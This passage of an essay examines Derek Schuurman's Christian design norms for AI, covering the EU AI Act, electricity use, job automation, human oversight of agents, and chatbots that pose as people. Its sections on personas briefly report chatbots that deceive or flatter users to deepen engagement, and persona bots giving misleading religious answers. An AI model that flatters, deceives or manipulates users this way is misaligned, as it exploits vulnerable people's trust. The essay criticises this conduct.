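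The ban also applies only to real-time identification, not to police searches of recorded footage, although the Commission counts remote biometric identification among the high-risk uses. Schuurman's summary is closer to what the European Parliament had wanted. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light for AI Act* reports that Parliament had supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance before negotiators settled on a weaker one.

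His other example, driverless cars, is less accurate. The lawyer Nils Lölfing explained in *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles* that the draft law's high-risk rules would not apply directly to autonomous vehicles. Several of them would instead reach carmakers through the separate law on approving vehicles for sale. The final Act kept this arrangement. Its Article 109, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, says that when regulators write rules for AI safety components in vehicles, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This is much weaker than requiring every maker of a driverless car to meet them.

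The Act does cover Schuurman's cases of jobs and loans. The Commission classes résumé-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as high-risk. The Act also gives some legal force to his idea that certain things should not be automated, because it bans predicting whether an individual will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A tool that weighs a prisoner's actual record might escape the ban.

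Most of these protections for job and loan applicants have not yet taken effect. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, followed in December 2026. The high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A July 2026 law postponed these rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

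One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Legislators seem to have as much trouble as engineers in turning fairness into a testable requirement.

The 2026 amendments settle one conflict that the design norms leave open. To compare a hiring program's errors across ethnic groups, a company has to know each applicant's ethnicity, which privacy law protects as personal information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. In some cases, the law therefore lets a company reduce applicants' privacy a little for the sake of justice. Schuurman's framework also allows this trade-off but doesn't specify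 when to make it.

### Electricity and stewardship

Schuurman illustrates the stewardship norm with AI's electricity use. He told the Calvin Institute of Christian Worship that AI can do wonderful things for people and the rest of creation, but is "very hungry for electricity", especially when companies train large language models. He asked, "Is this energy use sustainable?" but did not answer the question.

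Green Christian's essay *Remaining Profoundly Human* (2026) cites a United Nations forecast that the data centers that power AI could use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by the end of the decade (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). According to the essay, that is more than Japan uses now. Data centers also store photographs and stream films, so AI would not be responsible for all of this electricity use.

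The forecast supports Schuurman's concern, but it doesn't show whether such energy use is sustainable, which depends on how companies generate the power and what else needs it.

Under the stewardship norm, a designer should use a small model to sort a company's mail if it works as well as a large one. The table also includes a question about a product's whole life cycle, which covers the energy used to run a model as well as to train it, and the discarded hardware that Schuurman mentions.

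The norm is less helpful when the larger model is better at something that matters. Schuurman often praises the use of AI in drug discovery, where caring and stewardship can conflict. One question in the table is whether a design uses energy "wisely", which nobody can judge without deciding how much the drug is worth. A system for sorting recyclables is easier to judge, because an engineer can compare the electricity it uses with the energy the recycled material saves.

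Green Christian's essay argues that "excessive use of AI" is incompatible with the sustainable future God wants. This sounds stricter than "wisely", though "excessive" leaves as much to judgment.

Schuurman says that people need wisdom when norms conflict. In the post on ChatGPT he writes that norms are "not simply reducible to algorithms", and that computer scientists will need help from philosophers, theologians and social scientists. In his chapter in Swaner's *ACSI Leading Insights* (2024), a collection on AI for Christian schools, he also warns that AI tends to favor efficiency over other considerations, and says people must resist making efficiency absolute. By that standard, a bank can't defend an unfair scoring system just by pointing out that it is fast. His warning doesn't help the researcher with the drug, who has good reasons on both sides.

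Wise decisions by individual designers may not be enough to manage electricity use. A thousand companies could each reasonably conclude that their own model was worth the power, and together they could still overload the grid. None of them would see the problem by asking the table's questions about its own product, so grid operators and governments have to look at the total.

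## Automated jobs and chatbots that stand in for people

Driverless cars and scoring programs do most of their harm when they go wrong, but Schuurman also worries about machines that work well. A truck that drives itself perfectly still puts a driver out of work, and a chatbot that comforts people convincingly may give them less reason to turn to one another.

Schuurman borrows a principle from Joseph Weizenbaum, an early AI researcher, who wrote, "There are limits to what computers ought to be put to do." Improvements in computers can't disprove this principle, because it is about what people should do with them. When asked what concerned him about new technology in *Dr. Derek Schuurman*, an August 2019 Purpose Nation podcast interview, he included robots that mind children, robots that care for the elderly and sex robots.

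### Forecasts about jobs

Schuurman's writing on automation before 2019 included a 2013 newspaper column, "A Future Without Work?", and a 2016 essay, *Responsible Automation*. In his 2019 article, he cited two forecasts that seem to contradict each other. Researchers at Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk from AI and computerization, while the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk of disappearing.

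Most of the gap comes from what each group counted. The Oxford researchers rated whole occupations, so if software could do a bookkeeper's typical work, every bookkeeper's job counted as at risk. The OECD's researchers looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing. By their method, a bookkeeper who spends half the week advising clients might keep her job, although it would change. Both groups estimated what machines could technically do, not how many people would be out of work by a certain year.

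Those forecasts came before chatbots that can draft a contract. Brookings' *The Unexpected Visionary* describes an analysis of data from OpenAI which found that, in a reversal of earlier patterns, generative AI is likely to have the most impact on knowledge-intensive work in law, business, finance and creative fields. People had considered this work resistant to automation, though Schuurman had already passed on warnings about white-collar jobs in 2019. Like the earlier forecasts, this analysis concerns which jobs AI could affect, and Brookings adds that the technology was mostly augmenting human work at the time.

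The Purpose Nation host asked whether people entering the job market should worry that their jobs would be gone in 20 years. Schuurman gave no forecast. He talked about *Wall-E*, a film in which the passengers of an automated spaceship have grown feeble and the captain takes back control, and said that "technology does not determine our future". He had good reason to avoid predictions. Earlier in the interview, he recalled that in the early 2000s he and his fellow computer vision researchers would probably have laughed at the idea of a car that drove itself by sight, but such cars were on the road about ten years later.

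In 2019, Schuurman mentioned a Christianity Today article, *How to Have Hope in Humanless Economy*, that profiles Dean, a manager whose job was to find technology to make his company's data center more efficient. Dean estimated that a robot could do 80% to 90% of the work. In 2008 he shut down the company's last data center, and another 70 people lost their jobs. He said the employees were "devastated" and many felt worthless without a paycheck. Dean, a Christian, took some comfort in believing that God valued them apart from their work.

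Dean's belief may be true, but it doesn't help workers who lose their jobs pay rent. In his article, Schuurman asks separately how to approach possible job losses and how to "show care for those whose jobs are threatened". He doesn't answer either question there. Keeping them separate is still useful, because a company that has already decided to automate can give people early notice, retrain them or pay them while they look for work.

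### Six questions about a driverless truck

In the same article, Schuurman expected autonomous vehicles to disrupt driving jobs, possibly millions of them. He didn't work through Postman's six questions for any particular case, but a freight company that is thinking of buying driverless trucks could answer them like this:

1. **What problem does AI solve?** Drivers need wages and sleep, and tired drivers crash. A system that warns a drowsy driver would prevent some of the crashes without costing anyone a job.
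2. **Whose problem is it?** Crashes are a problem for everyone on the road, but wages are mainly a problem for the company. The company may also say that it can't find enough drivers, to which a driver might reply that it should pay more. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, include the claim that labor shortages make automation necessary among five common arguments that they set out to refute.
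3. **What problems will it create?** A truck with nobody aboard can't set out warning triangles after a breakdown, and one software fault could stop a whole fleet.
4. **Who will it hurt?** Drivers will suffer first, followed by the truck stops and motels that depend on them.
5. **How will it change language?** Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, calls its product the "Aurora Driver". If "driver" comes to mean software, people may find it easier to forget whose job it was.
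6. **Who will gain power?** A few software companies could end up setting terms for everyone who ships goods, while drivers would lose the power to strike.

None of this shows that the trucks should stay off the road. If they crash much less often than human drivers, keeping them off would lead to more deaths. But the answers suggest steps a company or government could take, such as starting with the routes drivers least want or using some of the savings to support people who lose their jobs.

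### Amplifying people or replacing them

Schuurman quotes the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who wrote that AI's original goals "sent the discipline off in the wrong direction". Brooks's alternative was intelligence amplification, which means building machines that work alongside a human mind instead of replacing it. Markoff (2024), in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, traces the choice between these goals to a split in computing sixty years earlier.

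Many of the uses Schuurman praises fit Brooks's idea. According to Gordon College's *Can AI Chatbots Reflect the Image of God?* (2024), a report on one of Schuurman's talks, these uses include systems that process medical data so doctors can spend more time with patients. He also welcomes robots for work that is "dull, dangerous or dirty", such as clearing land mines.

Riek and Irani reject two common arguments for such machines: that the jobs they take are undesirable, and that "augmenting rather than automating" will prevent people from losing work. The second argument could fail if, for example, an AI tool lets each of ten insurance clerks handle twice as many claims. If the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs only five clerks, even though the tool augments the work of those who stay.

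Brooks also expected a person working with a machine to outperform a machine working alone. That expectation looks less reliable now that AI agents can carry out long tasks by themselves, checking their progress and choosing the next step. Schuurman's 2019 article mentions a Google program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players. A person who overruled that program would usually choose a worse move.

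Intelligence amplification can still guide design if it becomes a rule that people make the decisions. An agent that writes a company's software overnight can stop and ask before it deletes customer records, and keep a log for an engineer to read in the morning. The engineer would write little of the code, but she would still choose the goal and decide whether to use the result.

However, checking work can be harder than doing it. Course notes from Schuurman's department at Calvin University quote research on why generative AI sometimes makes people less productive. One reason is that their role shifts "from production to evaluation", and another is that automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. An engineer who has to review ten thousand lines of unfamiliar code may approve them just to finish. Her approval then provides as little oversight as that of a weapons operator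 who has only seconds to decide.

### Machines that pose as people

Schuurman is stricter about chatbots that act as companions, therapists or pastors. In a November 2024 post for Christian Scholar's Review, *The Problem with Chatbot Personas*, he describes setting up ChatGPT to imitate the writer C. S. Lewis, who died in 1963. He greeted the chatbot as "Jack" and got a long, gracious reply. The post also discusses AI girlfriends, an "AI Jesus" and apps that imitate dead relatives.

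Schuurman argues that people are too easily captivated by what things can do, when they should first ask what things are. A chatbot is a machine, however well it talks, and making it pose as a person risks what he calls ontological confusion, the blurring of persons and machines. He thinks it is then a small step to using machines for child care or teaching. He also worries that people who form relationships with machines may become worse at forming them with one another, and quotes the social scientist Sherry Turkle on being "stranded in relationships that are only about one person".

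Some of these chatbots deceive people, but many of their users know they are talking to a machine. Schuurman recalls ELIZA, a chatbot that Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. Weizenbaum was startled by how emotionally some people responded to it, and by suggestions that such a program could automate psychotherapy. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, so a label identifying it as a machine would have told her nothing new, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it.

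Ontological confusion, or treating a machine as a person, therefore seems to be more a habit than a false belief. This makes it harder to prevent than fraud, and the harm is harder to prove. People cry over characters in novels without becoming worse friends, so Schuurman needs evidence that the habit carries over into real relationships. His post cites Turkle's warning but no data.

He does give fairly specific advice on design:

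- Don't give a chatbot a persona.
- Keep first-person pronouns such as "I" out of its replies.
- Don't present its output as coming from a person or an author.
- Leave people in roles that require human care, empathy, companionship or wisdom, "regardless of how well" machines perform them.

To show that a chatbot can be useful under these rules, Schuurman asked ChatGPT what Lewis might have thought of Christian Scholar's Review and told it not to assume a persona. It gave a short, informative answer without using "I". But he had to ask for this, and a lonely person looking for company won't, so the maker has to design the chatbot to answer without a persona. In 2026, Schuurman wrote for the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study center, that he tells his students not to create machines that pretend to be human.

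Schuurman has not always followed his own advice. WORLD's *Cyber-Tolkiens?* describes the "Kuyper-bot", named for the theologian Abraham Kuyper, which he built to explore whether such a tool could help people learn about great Christian thinkers. He also presented a "Pascal-bot" in July 2024, according to Calvin University's *Christian Wisdom for the Age of AI* page, less than four months before his post against personas. He may have changed his mind, or he may think that a demonstration for scholars is different from a companion sold to lonely people, which would be a sensible distinction but is not in his rules.

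The rules may also leave out much of what makes chatbots attractive. Peckham (2025), in *Living virtuously with AI chatbots*, blames their seemingly endless knowledge, authoritative answers and friendly behavior for drawing people into "deeper engagement". A chatbot with no name that never used "I" could still flatter its users and encourage them to keep talking.

### When the pastor is not available

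The Christian Reformed Church in North America's *Seeking Shalom through AI* (2024) asks readers to imagine a crisis in which they can't reach their pastor, but an AI pastor is available immediately. Schuurman told the denomination that pastoral care should be left to "those who do care". He accepts AI as a tool for researching sermons but objects to letting it write them, partly because the result would miss what a particular congregation was going through. A better model with access to the pastor's notes might overcome that. He also objects that AI has "no empathy, care, or awareness", which more fluent sermons would not change.

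The difficult case is someone who has nobody else to talk to that night. A writer in Christianity Today reports a possible benefit of AI here. An AI expert told him that people will tell a machine things they would never admit to a person, such as how much they drink, and that the same is true of questions about death and guilt. This is one expert's impression, but it is plausible. If it is right, the benefit probably comes from knowing that nobody is there to judge. A chatbot that convincingly posed as a pastor could lose that advantage, but Schuurman's rules would allow one that was plainly a machine, which the person could confess to and which could then help them reach someone who could come over.

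Personas also let companies use the authority of the figures their chatbots imitate. A believer who would be suspicious of religious advice from a software company might trust the same words from "Jesus". *Study Warns AI Jesus Chatbots Often Give Unbiblical Answers* reports on a professor's comparison of five chatbots that speak as Jesus. Two gave vague answers when asked whether there is a hell. The professor worried that no church groups had been involved and that the makers might have programmed the chatbots to bring in as much revenue as possible. The study is small and concerns the chatbots' answers, not their effect on users.

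### Barlow and the image of man

Jonathan Barlow, a historian of theology, is less worried that AI resembles people. He begins *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, his 2026 essay for the Theopolis Institute, with two contests between a man and a machine. In the more recent one, an intern named Aimé Gérard sorted 12,924 packages in ten hours, 192 more than a humanoid robot, and came away with blisters. Barlow thinks that people who take comfort in such victories concede too much, because they measure humans and machines on the same scale and the machines will keep improving.

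He calls this error "commensurability", and he thinks some Christians make it too when they try desperately to prove that AI can't really reason or create. Barlow believes people have dignity because God made them in his image and because Christ became human. He points out that Christ did not become an angel, even though angels can reason and speak.

He then describes AI as *imago hominis*, the image of man, in three senses. AI systems can do things that people do, such as using language and completing tasks. Their role is to serve people, and their makers reinforce this through training. They are also social, partly because they learned from human writing. He suggests that they may even be a gift from God to help people with their work. Barlow still wants people to distinguish themselves clearly from what they make, but he leaves open whether they should do so by avoiding personal pronouns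 for AI, making other design choices or keeping AI out of some parts of life.

In his reply for the Theopolis Institute, Schuurman agrees with Barlow about human dignity but argues "fervently" that designers must keep the distinction between humans and machines clear. He dislikes the phrase "image of man" because it blurs that distinction and reminds him of *Frankenstein*. He prefers Marshall McLuhan's more modest idea that machines extend particular human capacities. A telescope extends the eye, and a large language model extends people's ability to gather and sift information.

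Barlow describes current AI more accurately, since AI can hold conversations and run errands, which a telescope can't do. But Schuurman is right that designers can choose how much their machines resemble people. Brad Littlejohn, a Christian writer on technology policy, makes a related point in *Becoming What We Make*, his contribution to the same exchange. He writes that commensurability is "a feature, not a bug", because AI companies have deliberately built imitations of people and measured them against human performance.

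Barlow's warning also applies to some of what Schuurman says. When Schuurman dismisses AI as clever statistics, critics can reply that the next model will be more impressive. His argument that some roles belong to people no matter how well machines perform is stronger. It could hold however much machines improve at their tasks, but it would be hard to defend if a machine ever came to care about anyone.

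### Skills that fade

Adam Smith, a political philosopher at the University of Dubuque, thinks Schuurman is not worried enough. In *The Real Problem with Chatbot Personas*, he argues that people who treat machines as human risk becoming less human themselves. He objects even when Schuurman asks ChatGPT about Lewis without having it adopt a persona. Smith could see that ChatGPT's answer was "not inaccurate" because he had read Lewis's books. He doubts he would have bothered to read them if he had grown up with a chatbot that could read them for him.

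Schuurman shares some of this concern. His reply to Barlow cites McLuhan's warning that when a tool amplifies a skill, it also weakens that skill in the user. Driving makes people less fit to walk, and Schuurman fears that handing their thinking to AI will weaken their minds in the same way. This is a problem for intelligence amplification too. Engineers who check an agent's code rely on judgment they developed by writing code, and the next generation may write very little.

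Isaac Willour, who represents investors in talks with large companies, defends some offloading in his own piece for the Theopolis Institute. His example is AI that analyzes data to help stop people from grooming children in online games. Even a team of moderators could not review that much material, and reviewing it can do them serious psychological harm. He also notes that hardly anyone agonizes over flying to a relative's wedding.

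Willour is right that people can give up some skills, or use machines for things they could never have done themselves. The loss is serious when they still need the skill, either to notice that the machine is wrong or to take over when it fails. Some of Schuurman's colleagues already teach with this in mind. In Spark, the business professor Philip Johnson says he sometimes tells students not to use AI on an assignment because it would stop them from learning what the assignment is meant to teach. He also describes AI agents that let students practice negotiating. A professor can require students to work without AI, but an engineer with a deadline has to choose the slower method herself.

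In his 2024 talk at Gordon College, Schuurman said that people should look for things that "alleviate burdens while not destroying what's good". His 2019 article also quotes the writer Geoff Colvin, who asks which activities people will insist that other humans perform, whatever computers can do. Schuurman can't use Colvin's question to decide which activities to leave to humans, because some people are already happy with an AI girlfriend. He needs Weizenbaum's question of what computers "ought" to do, which allows him to say that these people are missing something good.

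By that standard, a truck driver's work is very different from a pastor's. A pastor's hospital visit matters partly because someone chose to come, but hauling lumber doesn't require anyone to care about the load. Ontological confusion is therefore no reason to keep human drivers, and the case for protecting them has to rest on what losing the job would do to them.

Many jobs contain both kinds of work. A nurse fills in charts and also sits with frightened patients. If software takes over the charts and she spends the extra hour with her patients, it has helped her. If the hospital instead uses the time saved to employ fewer nurses, a manager has chosen to replace some of them with the same software.
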